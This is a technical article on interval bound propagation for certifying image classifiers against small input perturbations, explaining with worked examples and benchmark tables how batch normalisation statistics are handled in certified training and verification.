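# Interval bound propagation through neural networks with normalisation layers

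## Interval bounds, certified accuracy and batch normalisation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed limits on the outputs of a neural network when its input may vary within a fixed range. It starts from a lower and an upper limit on every input number, pushes both through the network one layer at a time, and ends with a lower and an upper limit on every output. Researchers use it mainly on image classifiers, to prove that no small change to a given image can alter the predicted class, and to train classifiers for which such proofs succeed. Most of those classifiers contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using a mean and a standard deviation. Most of the difficulties in combining IBP with batch normalisation depend on how the mean and standard deviation are obtained when the input is a range.

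Proofs of robustness are useful because classifiers with high accuracy can fail after changes too slight for a person to notice, and an attacker can search for such changes systematically. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the classifier's error and pulls them back whenever they leave the permitted range. A failed search does not prove that no such change exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give the example of a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. PGD, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no harmful change to the image, but an exhaustive solver found one within the same limits that made the network classify the digit as a two.

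### The box and the robustness question

An image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and ε is the perturbation radius. The permitted inputs are all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i. They form a box centred at x, called the ℓ∞ ball because the ℓ∞ norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry. For a 32×32 colour image and ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can change by up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, independently of the others.

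The classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. It is robust at x if the logit zₜ of the true class t exceeds every other logit zⱼ at every point of the box, which means that the maximum of zⱼ − zₜ over the box is negative for each wrong class j. Computing this maximum exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recall in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so it can become impractically slow as networks grow. An upper bound takes much less computation, and if it is negative for every wrong class, this proves that the network is robust at x. If it is positive for some class, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose.

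### Two rules for propagating a box

IBP keeps an interval [l, u] for every activation. It is often easier to store the centre c = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2 instead. At the input, c is the image and every entry of r is ε.

An affine layer, which may be fully connected or convolutional, multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. It maps centre and radius separately:

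c_new = Wc + b,  r_new = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The reason is simple enough. To make a weighted sum as large as possible, push every input with a positive weight to its upper end and every input with a negative weight to its lower end. Each input then adds its radius times the size of its weight. Gowal and colleagues note that this form needs two matrix multiplications, where working directly with l and u needs four.

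A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Since it never decreases, its minimum and maximum over an interval occur at the endpoints, so IBP computes l_new = max(0, l) and u_new = max(0, u). If l is at least 0, the neuron is active throughout the box and the interval is unchanged. If u is at most 0, the neuron is inactive throughout the box and the interval shrinks to the point 0. If zero lies strictly between l and u, the neuron is unstable. The same rule works for any increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid.

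A small example is the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0.4, 0.6]. Both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. Their sum has centre 1 and radius 0.2, so it lies in [0.8, 1.2]. Their difference has centre 0 and the same radius, so it lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. The first ReLU leaves its interval unchanged, while the second is unstable and returns [0, 0.2]. IBP therefore bounds y between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

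The true range is [0.8, 1.2]. The formula reduces to 2x₂ when x₁ is at least x₂ and to x₁ + x₂ otherwise, and neither can drop below 0.8. Reaching 0.6 would require x₁ = 0.4 in the first term and x₁ = 0.6 in the second. Each interval gives only the lower and upper bounds of one activation, not how it varies with the others, so the last step combines extremes that never occur together. The hidden intervals are all exact, so the error comes only from combining two terms that share their inputs.

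IBP gives exact bounds when neurons share no inputs. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark study of robust training, uses the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with inputs in [−1, 1], for which IBP gives the exact range, [0, 2]. In real networks, neurons share inputs throughout, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that the excess width grows from layer to layer, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

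### From output bounds to a certificate and a loss

At the last layer, IBP gives an interval for every logit. The worst case within these intervals is the vector ẑ, which contains the lower bound for the true class and the upper bounds for all the others. If the true class still has the largest entry in ẑ, no point in the box can change the prediction, so the image is certified.

Gowal and colleagues tighten this check by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction zⱼ − zₜ and bounding the difference directly. Suppose a hidden activation a lies in [0, 1] and the logits are 2a + 1 for the true class and 2a for the other, so the true class always wins by exactly 1. Bounding the logits separately gives the intervals [1, 3] and [0, 2], which overlap and so don't prove that the true class wins. Merging cancels a and gives the margin of 1, but it removes the looseness of the final layer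 only. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a small robust network in which the wrong class always trails by at least 0.3. IBP can only show that the wrong class leads by at most 0.6, so it cannot prove that the network is robust.

The same bounds also give a training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, equals ln(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₜ)), summed over the wrong classes j, so it rises whenever any of the differences rises. Cross-entropy computed on ẑ is therefore at least as large as the loss at any point of the box. Certified training minimises this upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss at a point found by PGD, which may not be the worst one.

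Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, were the first to train networks with interval bounds. They took the idea from abstract interpretation, a technique of program analysis that runs a program on whole sets of values at once. Gowal and colleagues then made it competitive. Their loss is

L = κ · (cross-entropy on the clean logits) + (1 − κ) · (cross-entropy on ẑ)

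and their schedule matters as much as the formula. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2, while ε starts at 0, where the two terms coincide, and climbs slowly to its target. Without the gradual rise in ε the method did not work well. With it, the share of CIFAR-10 test images without a proof at ε = 8/255 fell from the 78.22% of the best earlier single model to 67.96%.

IBP's crude bounds train better networks than more careful bounds do, which is a little surprising. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network adapting during training. The bounds are functions of the weights, so gradient descent can find weights that make them tight. On a toy problem with thirteen points in the plane, they plotted the exact set of reachable outputs against the IBP box. The box was very loose at the start but had closed in on the set by step 800. IBP's speed also helps, since it takes about as much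 computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, an epoch of IBP training took 3.5 seconds, against 1.5 for standard training, 8.5 for adversarial training and about two minutes for a rival certified method. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

### Certified accuracy depends on the verifier

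Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust within ε. Many papers report its complement, verified error. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, because a verifier can fail to prove that a robust image is robust. Two kinds of verifier are in common use.

Certified accuracy can be measured with IBP alone, which takes almost no time, or with complete verification, which settles every case if given enough time. Complete verification usually uses branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into the cases where it is active and inactive, and bounds each case again. Each case is easier because that ReLU is now linear. The number of cases can double with every split, so experimenters set a time limit and count unfinished images as failures.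 Gowal and colleagues used mixed-integer programming instead and stopped after ten minutes per image.

For their network at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, verified error was 55.88% by IBP alone and 49.98% by the slower solver. At 8/255 the gap nearly vanished, 68.44% against 67.96%. The difference can be far larger. Mao and colleagues trained one network with plain IBP and another with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes a little of the IBP loss into adversarial training, and certified both at 2/255:

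| Training method | Natural accuracy | Certified, IBP alone | Certified, complete verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 64.41% |

IBP alone certifies little or nothing for the better network. Comparisons of certified accuracy therefore need to use the same verifier for both networks, and preferably the same time limit.

PGD gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since any image on which the attack succeeds is not robust. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the gap between those two can be very large. A network that Mao and colleagues trained adversarially kept 72.41% accuracy under strong attack at 2/255, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

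A certificate covers only the inputs inside the box, so it generally doesn't cover rotations, shifts or changes in brightness. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that, for a new image without a label, it guarantees that the prediction is the same across the box, but that prediction may be wrong.

### Batch normalisation and its two modes

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the layer to make ordinary training faster. Batch normalisation (BN) usually sits between an affine layer and its ReLU, and turns each activation x into

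y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. Each channel, the grid of activations that one convolutional filter produces, has its own four values, which apply at every position in the grid. In practice, σ is the square root of the sum of the variance and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Papers often call this constant ε too, but it is unrelated to the perturbation radius.

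In training mode, μ and σ come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. With m images and a p × q grid of positions, each channel's μ and σ come from m·p·q values, or 131,072 for 128 images and a 32×32 grid. A fully connected layer has no grid, so each unit has only m values. Gradients also flow back through μ and σ. Ioffe and Szegedy report that early models blew up when the normalisation was computed outside the gradient step.

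In test mode μ and σ are constants, so each prediction depends only on its own input. The constants are either running statistics, which are exponential moving averages of the batch means and variances kept during training, or population statistics, computed in a fresh pass over training data once the weights are final. Mao and colleagues use population statistics because running statistics lag behind.

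With μ and σ fixed, BN multiplies by γ/σ and adds a constant, so it is an affine layer and the rules above cover it. In training mode, BN divides by a σ that changes as the images vary within their boxes, so neither rule applies directly.

### Benchmarks and the CNN7 network

Three image collections carry nearly all the evidence. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3, with 0.4 in some papers. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, at 2/255 and 8/255. TinyImageNet has 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, at 1/255. Mao and colleagues report these results for plain IBP training, with complete verification and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

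| Data set | ε | Natural accuracy, standard training | Natural accuracy, IBP training | Certified accuracy, IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 26.77% | 19.82% |

Outside MNIST, the loss in natural accuracy is large. Certified accuracy also varies with the random seed. At 2/255 it averaged 55.32% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, so a half-point gain on that benchmark is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Kaulen and colleagues searched the settings of several methods more thoroughly and often found better combinations of natural and certified accuracy than earlier papers had published.

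All the networks in the table use the CNN7 architecture. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) lists a version for 200 classes, with five convolutions of 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, a linear layer of 512 units and an output layer. The largest network in Gowal and colleagues' main experiments, which had 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10, has the same layout apart from BN and a stride that varies with the data set. The 2022 version has BN only after the convolutions. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also puts it after the hidden linear layer, as do Mao and colleagues, so results reported for CNN7 do not always come from the same network.

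## Bounds through batch normalisation at test time and in training

Every version of CNN7 needs a rule for taking an interval through BN. In test mode BN is an affine layer, so an interval with centre c and radius r becomes

c_new = γ(c − μ)/σ + β,  r_new = |γ| r/σ

The absolute value is needed because γ can become negative during training. For example, with μ = 2, σ = 1, γ = −2 and β = 0, the interval [0.5, 1.5] maps to [1, 3], with the lower end going to 3 and the upper end to 1. The centre and radius formulas give this result without a special case. Code that maps l and u directly has to check the sign of γ. TorchLean's *BatchNorm operator bounds (IBP + affine)*, a documentation page for a neural-network library written in the proof checker Lean, lists both cases.

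### Why BN adds no looseness in test mode

IBP loses precision when a layer combines terms that share inputs. Test-mode BN avoids this loss because each output is a monotonic function of one input, so BN maps the exact range of an activation to the exact range of its output.

Folding BN into the affine layer before it does not change the IBP bounds. Let the affine layer have weights W, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds γ/σ for each neuron. Applied layer by layer, IBP gives the radius |W|r after the affine layer and |D||W|r after BN. The folded layer has weights DW, so its radius is |DW|r. Because D is diagonal, each entry of DW is a single product dᵢWᵢⱼ, whose absolute value is |dᵢ||Wᵢⱼ|. So |DW| = |D||W|, and the two radii are equal. The centres are equal too, since both methods apply the same affine map to c.

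Two ordinary affine layers in a row don't have this property, because an entry of a general matrix product is a sum whose terms can cancel. That is why merging the last layer with the subtraction of logits can tighten the bound.

This also works with a diagonal matrix on the right, since |WD| = |W||D|. A BN layer after a ReLU therefore folds into the next affine layer without changing the box. In a convolutional network, D has the same value at every position of a channel, so folding rescales each filter and the result is still a convolution. TorchLean uses the same product for linear bounds, which describe each activation with a linear function of the input, whereas IBP uses only two numbers. A complete verifier can fold every BN layer before it starts.

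BN can still change the width of an interval. When σ is below 1, the interval widens, but the true range of the activation grows by the same factor. Shi and colleagues point out this widening and describe the bounds as looser, although they are no looser relative to the true range. With σ = 0.1 and γ = 1, an interval of width 0.2 around a true range of width 0.1 becomes an interval of width 2 around a true range of width 1, so IBP overestimates the range by a factor of two both before and after BN. The new radius r/σ is the old radius measured in standard deviations of the channel.

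BN can also change which neurons are unstable, because it shifts activations relative to zero, where the next ReLU bends. For nonzero γ, a neuron is unstable after BN when |c − μ + βσ/γ| < r. If β = 0, σ drops out of the condition, and the neuron is unstable exactly when μ lies strictly inside its interval before BN. BN can even switch a stable neuron from active to inactive, as it does for the interval [0.5, 1.5] when μ = 2, β = 0 and γ > 0.

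### Training mode: one batch, several intervals

In training mode, if every image in the batch can vary within its own box, μ and σ vary too, so the output for one image depends on the perturbations of the others.

A batch of four numbers is enough to compare the ways of dealing with this. One channel receives the clean values 1, 1, 3 and 3, so μ = 2 and σ = 1. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the clean outputs are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Each input has radius 0.5, so the first lies in the interval [0.5, 1.5].

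The simplest treatment is to fix μ and σ at their clean values and apply the test-mode rule, which gives the first value the interval [−1.5, −0.5].

**Bounded statistics.** A bound that holds however the four values move must account for changes in μ and σ. The mean lies in [1.5, 2.5], reaching its limits when all four values move down or all four move up. The standard deviation lies in [0.5, 1.5]. It is smallest when the two groups move towards each other, to 1.5 and 2.5, and largest when they move apart, to 0.5 and 3.5. The difference x − μ therefore lies in [0.5 − 2.5, 1.5 − 1.5] = [−2, 0]. Dividing by the smallest σ, 0.5, gives [−4, 0], which is four times as wide as the interval from fixed statistics.

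This interval is sound but very loose. An output of −4 is impossible here, because μ = 2.5 requires all the values to rise and σ = 0.5 requires the two 3s to fall. Whatever the box, no batch of four can produce an output below −√3, or about −1.73, because the four normalised values always sum to 0 and their squares sum to 4 (or slightly less, given the constant in the denominator). The true range over this box is about [−1.51, −0.30], and the batch 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 gives the lower extreme.

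IBP would give an even wider interval than [−4, 0], which relies on the exact range of σ. Applied to each operation inside BN in turn, IBP would put x − μ in [−2, 0] for the two small values and in [0, 2] for the two large ones. All four squares would lie in [0, 4], and σ in [0, 2]. Because σ could then be zero, only the tiny constant in the denominator keeps the bound finite. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* sets this constant to 0.00001 by default, which gives an interval of roughly [−632, 0] for the two small values.

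Bounding the batch statistics still widens the intervals when the radius is smaller. At a radius of 0.05, fixed statistics give [−1.05, −0.95] and bounded statistics give [−1.16, −0.86], which is about three times as wide. CNN7 with BN after the hidden linear layer has six BN layers. If each tripled the width relative to fixed statistics, the last intervals would be 729 times as wide.

A larger batch does not help either if every image may move. Suppose half the values in a large batch are 1 and half are 3. The first value, a 1, can drop to 0.5 while the others move to 1.5 and 2.5, which leaves μ near 2 and σ near 0.5 and takes the output to about −3. The exact range approaches [−3, 0], so bounding the statistics gives a result that is not so far off, while the interval [−1.5, −0.5] from fixed statistics misses most of the range.

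If only one image in the batch of four is perturbed, the exact range of the first output is [−1.21, −0.70]. This is narrower than the range computed with fixed statistics, because μ and σ partly follow the perturbed value. In a large batch, one image hardly changes μ or σ, and the range approaches [−1.5, −0.5]. Fixed statistics are therefore about right for one perturbed image among many clean ones, but they seriously underestimate the effect of an attacker who controls the whole batch.

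**Separate statistics.** Passing the lower ends and the upper ends through an ordinary BN layer as if they were two batches can wrongly collapse an interval to a point, as though there were no perturbation. For example, the lower ends 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and the upper ends 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. Both passes send the first value to −1.

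This is unsound. If only the first value moves, to 1.5, then μ = 2.125 and σ ≈ 0.89, and its output is about −0.70. The bounds collapse because the lower ends are the clean batch shifted down by 0.5, and subtracting the mean removes any shift that the whole batch shares. The same happens in any channel whose values all have the same radius.

That case is usual at the first BN layer of a convolutional network. The radius after the first convolution is |W|ε, which doesn't depend on the image, so all the values in a channel have the same radius except near the image borders, where padding changes it. Separate statistics would therefore erase nearly all of the perturbation at that layer.

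When the radii are unequal, the computed lower bound can exceed the upper bound. For example, if the first value keeps its radius of 0.5 and the other three have a radius of 1, the first value's lower end maps to −0.70 and its upper end to −1.21.

**Pooled statistics.** In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) train classifiers with IBP on a sequence of tasks. Their BN layer puts the lower and upper ends of the intervals into one tensor, computes a single mean and variance from it, and normalises both ends with them, swapping the ends if γ is negative. The pooled mean is the mean of the interval centres, and the pooled variance is the variance of the centres plus the average squared radius. For the batch of four, this gives a variance of 1 + 0.25, so σ ≈ 1.12 and the first interval becomes [−1.34, −0.45].

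Batch normalisation applies the same mean μ and standard deviation σ to the lower and upper bounds, so the bounds cannot cross, and the interval is exact for a network with μ and σ fixed at those values. When σ is computed from the bounds, however, wide intervals raise it, which shrinks the layer's output bounds. Researchers disagree about whether to compute μ and σ from clean or perturbed inputs.

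### The rule in certified training

The usual choice is fixed statistics from clean inputs. Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, write the rule out as an algorithm for both modes. Each BN layer receives three things: the clean activations, the lower bounds and the upper bounds. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. In training mode, compute μ and the variance from the clean activations of the batch. In test mode, use the running statistics.
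2. Subtract μ from the lower and upper bounds and divide both by σ.
3. Take half the sum of the two results, multiply it by γ and add β to get the new centre.
4. Take half their difference and multiply it by |γ| to get the new radius.
5. Normalise the clean activations with the same μ, σ, γ and β.
6. In training mode, update the running statistics with the clean mean and variance.

Sridhar and colleagues credit the rule to the developers of auto_LiRPA, a software library that automatically derives bounds for neural networks. Shi and colleagues also compute μ and σ from unperturbed data.

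The clean activations have to be propagated along with the bounds because they are generally not the centres of the intervals. The two are equal until the first ReLU, which can make them differ. For example, a neuron with clean value −0.1 and interval [−0.5, 0.3] has clean value 0 and interval [0, 0.3] after the ReLU, and the centre of the new interval is 0.15. Statistics computed from the centres would therefore differ from the clean statistics in every later layer.

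Fixed statistics are constant with respect to the perturbation, but they still depend on the weights. The algorithm has no step that stops gradients from flowing through them, so in this respect it matches ordinary BN training.

### Which network a certificate covers

A certificate computed in test mode covers only the function defined by the weights, every γ and β, and the stored μ and σ of every BN layer. It applies to the deployed classifier if that classifier runs in test mode with the same values.

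Certified training minimises a bound for a slightly different network from the one used at test time, because its BN layers treat the clean statistics of the current batch as constants. Suppose that the running statistics are μ = 2.1 and σ = 0.9 when the batch 1, 1, 3, 3 arrives, and that the first value can vary over [0.5, 1.5]. Its training bound is [−1.5, −0.5], while its test-mode bound is [−1.78, −0.67]. Each interval is exact for its own network. A training image may therefore be certified during training but not afterwards, or the reverse, so the final certified accuracy has to come from a separate run in test mode.

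The two networks differ less when the batch represents the training set well. In a fully connected layer with 128 independently drawn images, the batch mean typically differs from the training-set mean by about σ/√128, or 9% of a standard deviation. A convolutional channel averages over many more values, but neighbouring positions are correlated, so the error shrinks less than it would with independent values.

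The stored statistics are part of the certified function, so changing them invalidates the certificate even if the weights stay the same. This can happen by accident if a batch is run through the network in training mode. With PyTorch's default momentum of 0.1, each such batch moves the stored mean a tenth of the way towards the batch mean. If the stored mean is 2 and the batch mean is 3, the new stored mean is 2.1. Recomputing the population statistics or adapting them to a new set of images also requires certifying the network again.

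The certificate does not hold for a model that uses batch statistics when deployed. Suppose an image produces the value 1 in some channel. If the other three images in the batch have the values 1, 3 and 3, BN turns the 1 into −1 and the following ReLU outputs 0. If they all have the value 0, BN turns the 1 into about 1.73, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The image is the same in both cases, so no box around it can capture the difference. Someone who can choose the other images in a batch could change a certified prediction without changing the certified image.

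Bounds that hold for every possible choice of the other images in the batch can be computed, but they are too loose to be useful. Whatever the input, a normalised value in a batch of m numbers can lie anywhere between −√(m − 1) and √(m − 1), which is about ±11.3 for 128 images in a fully connected layer. With a batch of one, x − μ is always zero in a fully connected layer, so every unit outputs β for every image. Layers that normalise each input separately, such as layer normalisation, don't depend on the rest of the batch, but their statistics still change with the perturbation.

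### How software handles the two modes

In PyTorch, a flag switches a BN layer between training and evaluation modes, and the layer normally stores its running mean and variance in two arrays called buffers. Setting the flag to evaluation usually gives test-mode behaviour. However, according to a comment in the copy of the code in Android's source repository, the layer uses batch statistics in training mode and also in evaluation mode if the buffers don't exist. They don't exist if the programmer created the layer with track_running_stats switched off. Such a model's outputs depend on the whole batch even in evaluation mode, so a certificate for it as deployed would have to cover the other images too.

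The ONNX format, which developers use to move trained networks between tools, makes the constants explicit. Its *BatchNormalization* operator has five required inputs: the activations, the scale γ, the shift β, a mean and a variance. In inference mode, which is the default, the mean and variance should be the stored estimates. A network exported in this mode with its stored estimates completely specifies the function to certify.

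Users of auto_LiRPA define only the ordinary forward computation, and the library derives bounds for each part of the resulting graph. It supports several methods, including IBP. Early versions couldn't handle BN. Lightrun's *BatchNorm2d support*, a copy of a thread from the project's issue tracker, shows a user's network failing once it contained a BN layer. On 3 July 2020 a maintainer announced a version that supported BN, with an 18-layer residual network as the example.

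Sridhar and colleagues use a rule from the library's developers, under which the same call gives two kinds of bound depending on the mode. In training mode, the bounds use the clean statistics of the batch the user supplies. This is right for computing a training loss but wrong for reporting certified accuracy, because the number of certified images would depend on how the user divided the test set into batches. In test mode, the bounds use the stored statistics and don't depend on the batch.

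TorchLean covers only test mode and describes both interval and linear bounds as exact for each output. The theorem it lists for linear bounds establishes only that the result again consists of a matrix and an offset. The algebra of the scale and the offset implies that the bounds contain every possible output.

Folding the BN layers into their neighbours before certification avoids most of these risks. The folded network has the same outputs and IBP box as the test-mode network, apart from rounding, but it has no running statistics to overwrite and no mode to set wrongly.

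## Statistics from clean inputs or from perturbed inputs

A folded network has one μ and one σ per channel, and IBP gives valid bounds whatever their values are. Training can therefore compute them from different activations without making the bounds invalid. Most certified training uses the clean images of the batch, some newer methods use attacked copies of those images, and SHIELD uses the ends of the intervals. The choice matters because training tightens the bounds for values of μ and σ that differ from those in the certified network.

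### A training step with clean statistics

Shi and colleagues compute μ and σ from clean inputs, following *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* by Wong and colleagues (2018) and the work of Xu and colleagues (2020) on auto_LiRPA. Mao and colleagues call using clean statistics the best practice so far.

The batch 1, 1, 3, 3 with radius 0.5 can illustrate a whole training step. Suppose the BN output goes through a ReLU with output a, and the logit of class A minus the logit of class B is 2a − 1. The two images with the value 3 belong to class A, and the other two to class B.

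In the clean pass, with μ = 2 and σ = 1 as before, a is 0, 0, 1 and 1. The correct class's logit is 1 higher than the other logit for all four images, so the clean cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31.

The interval pass reuses the same μ and σ. For the class B images, the interval [−1.5, −0.5] lies below zero, so a is 0 and the lead stays at 1. For the class A images, a lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the lead can drop to 0 and the worst-case loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The worst-case loss averages 0.50 over the batch. With κ = 1/2 in the loss of Gowal and colleagues, the total is about 0.41.

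The gradient of this total with respect to the weights then includes their effect on μ and σ, so different updates help. Doubling the weights before BN doubles both the radius and σ, so r/σ stays the same. Shrinking the weights also leaves r/σ unchanged, although it would narrow the intervals in a network without BN. Spreading the clean activations apart does help. If they move to 0.9, 0.9, 3.1 and 3.1 while the radius stays at 0.5, σ rises to 1.1, and the lower end of a for class A rises from 0.50 to about 0.55.

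Finally, the layer moves its running mean and variance towards the clean batch values.

At the first BN layer, the normalised radius is r/σ, where r is ε times the sum of the filter's absolute weights and σ is the standard deviation of the filter's response across clean images. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.9. At ε = 8/255, a filter that adds the pixels has a normalised radius of 0.13, while a filter that subtracts one from the other has 0.56. Both filters have the same r, but the difference between two similar pixels varies little from image to image, so the second filter has a smaller σ. As the correlation approaches 1, the second filter's normalised radius grows until only the tiny constant in the denominator limits it.

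### The case for clean statistics

Natural accuracy is measured on clean images, and every certificate covers a box centred on a clean image. If the running statistics also come from clean images, the training and test bounds use estimates of the same quantities. Larger batches and population statistics reduce the remaining differences, which come from batch sampling and the lag of the running averages.

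Clean statistics also keep the IBP bounds independent of any attack. If the statistics came from PGD examples, the bounds could change with the number of PGD steps, which would be odd because they are supposed to cover every point in the box. This issue doesn't arise with the original IBP loss, since training runs no attack.

### Statistics from attacked images

Methods that combine IBP with adversarial training already pass attacked images through the network. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) studies losses with a coefficient α that runs from 0 (the adversarial loss) to 1 (the IBP loss). One of these, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average of the two.

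Their training step on CNN7 starts with the attack, which they run with the network in evaluation mode. The attacked images then go through the network in training mode, which gives the adversarial loss and the μ and σ of every BN layer. IBP propagates the box around the clean image using the same μ and σ, and the optimiser takes a gradient step on the combined loss. For evaluation, they use statistics from both the original images and the attacks from training. They say that using perturbed data for the bounds departs from Shi and colleagues and from Müller and colleagues, whose method, SABR, applies IBP to a small box around an attacked image.

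The paper explains briefly that the bounds use the same statistics as the adversarial logits, and that earlier losses for this architecture had no term for those logits. Its definition of the losses gives a stronger reason to share the statistics. The combined loss must lie between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss, so the adversarial loss must not exceed the IBP loss. This follows if the attacked image is in the box and both passes use the same network, but passes with different statistics use different networks.

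This ordering can fail for the batch of four. Suppose the attack moves the values 1, 1, 3, 3 to 1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5. The attacked batch has μ = 1.75 and σ ≈ 0.83, so the first output is −0.30. The interval from clean statistics, [−1.5, −0.5], doesn't contain this output, but the interval from the attacked batch's statistics, [−1.51, −0.30], does.

Sharing statistics does not guarantee this ordering in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments at 2/255. The attack radius there is 4.2/255 while the IBP box keeps its radius of 2/255, so an attacked image can lie well outside the box, and its loss may exceed the IBP loss.

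The weights in the loss give a second argument. For MTL-IBP on that benchmark, α is 0.004, so 99.6% of the weight falls on the adversarial loss. A clean pass would only supply statistics. The argument is weaker at 8/255, where α is 0.5.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) go further in the same direction in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, which tests whether certified training also helps networks withstand actual attacks. They keep BN in training mode throughout training, even while computing the attack, and take the statistics for the IBP bounds from the attacked batch. Clean images enter the network only in a few cases, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that needs the gradient at the clean image. Evaluation uses the running statistics from training, which therefore come almost entirely from perturbed images. This suits a study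 of accuracy under attack, but is a less obvious choice when natural accuracy matters equally. When training with the IBP loss alone, they too use clean batch statistics.

### How far apart the two sets of statistics can be

At the first BN layer, each clean activation is the centre of its interval. An attack within the box can therefore move each activation, and hence the batch mean, by at most r. It can also change the standard deviation by at most r, because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, and the perturbations lie between −r and r, so their standard deviation is at most r.

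For the two filters above at ε = 2/255, r is 3% of σ for the filter that adds the pixels and 14% for the one that subtracts them. At 8/255 the limits are 13% and 56%. The two rules nearly agree on some channels and may disagree strongly on others, even within a single layer. A real attack usually stays below these limits, because reaching them requires coordinated shifts in the channel across all images. Deeper layers have no such simple limit, because the attacked activations that reach them have already passed through BN layers with different constants.

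### Statistics from the joined bounds

SHIELD's pooled statistics come from neither clean nor attacked activations, since Krukowski and colleagues compute them from the joined lower and upper ends of the intervals. With m intervals that have centres cᵢ and radii rᵢ, this gives 2m numbers. Their mean is the mean c̄ of the centres, because each −rᵢ cancels a +rᵢ. Their variance is

σ² = (1/2m) Σ [(cᵢ − rᵢ − c̄)² + (cᵢ + rᵢ − c̄)²]

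Expanding the squares produces the cross terms −2rᵢ(cᵢ − c̄) and +2rᵢ(cᵢ − c̄), which cancel. What remains is

σ² = (1/m) Σ [(cᵢ − c̄)² + rᵢ²] = Var(c) + mean(r²)

If all the radii are equal, the normalised radius before scaling by γ is r/√(Var(c) + r²), which is below 1 for any r. With clean statistics it is r/σ, which grows without bound as r increases. The table below assumes that the centres equal the clean values and have a variance of 1, as in the batch of four.

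| Radius before BN | Normalised radius, clean statistics | Normalised radius, joined bounds | Standard deviation of the normalised centres, joined bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When the radii differ, a single normalised radius can exceed 1. The mean of the squared normalised radii stays below 1, so none can exceed √m.

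The last column shows that wide intervals shrink the differences between images along with the radius. At a radius of 2, the normalised radius is twice the standard deviation of the centres, the same as with clean statistics. The joined rule keeps the numbers small but doesn't make it easier to tell the images' intervals apart.

Keeping the numbers small can still help early in training, when very wide intervals may make the loss very large, but it weakens the incentive to narrow wide intervals. Raising r from 2.0 to 2.1 raises the normalised radius by 0.1 with clean statistics but by less than 0.01 with joined bounds. With joined bounds, the gradient through the radius therefore nearly disappears where the bounds are loosest.

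The joined variance is also roughly what a large batch would have if every activation moved to a randomly chosen end of its interval. SHIELD's rule therefore resembles using perturbed statistics, except that it perturbs each layer separately, and there may be no image in the box that produces those activations.

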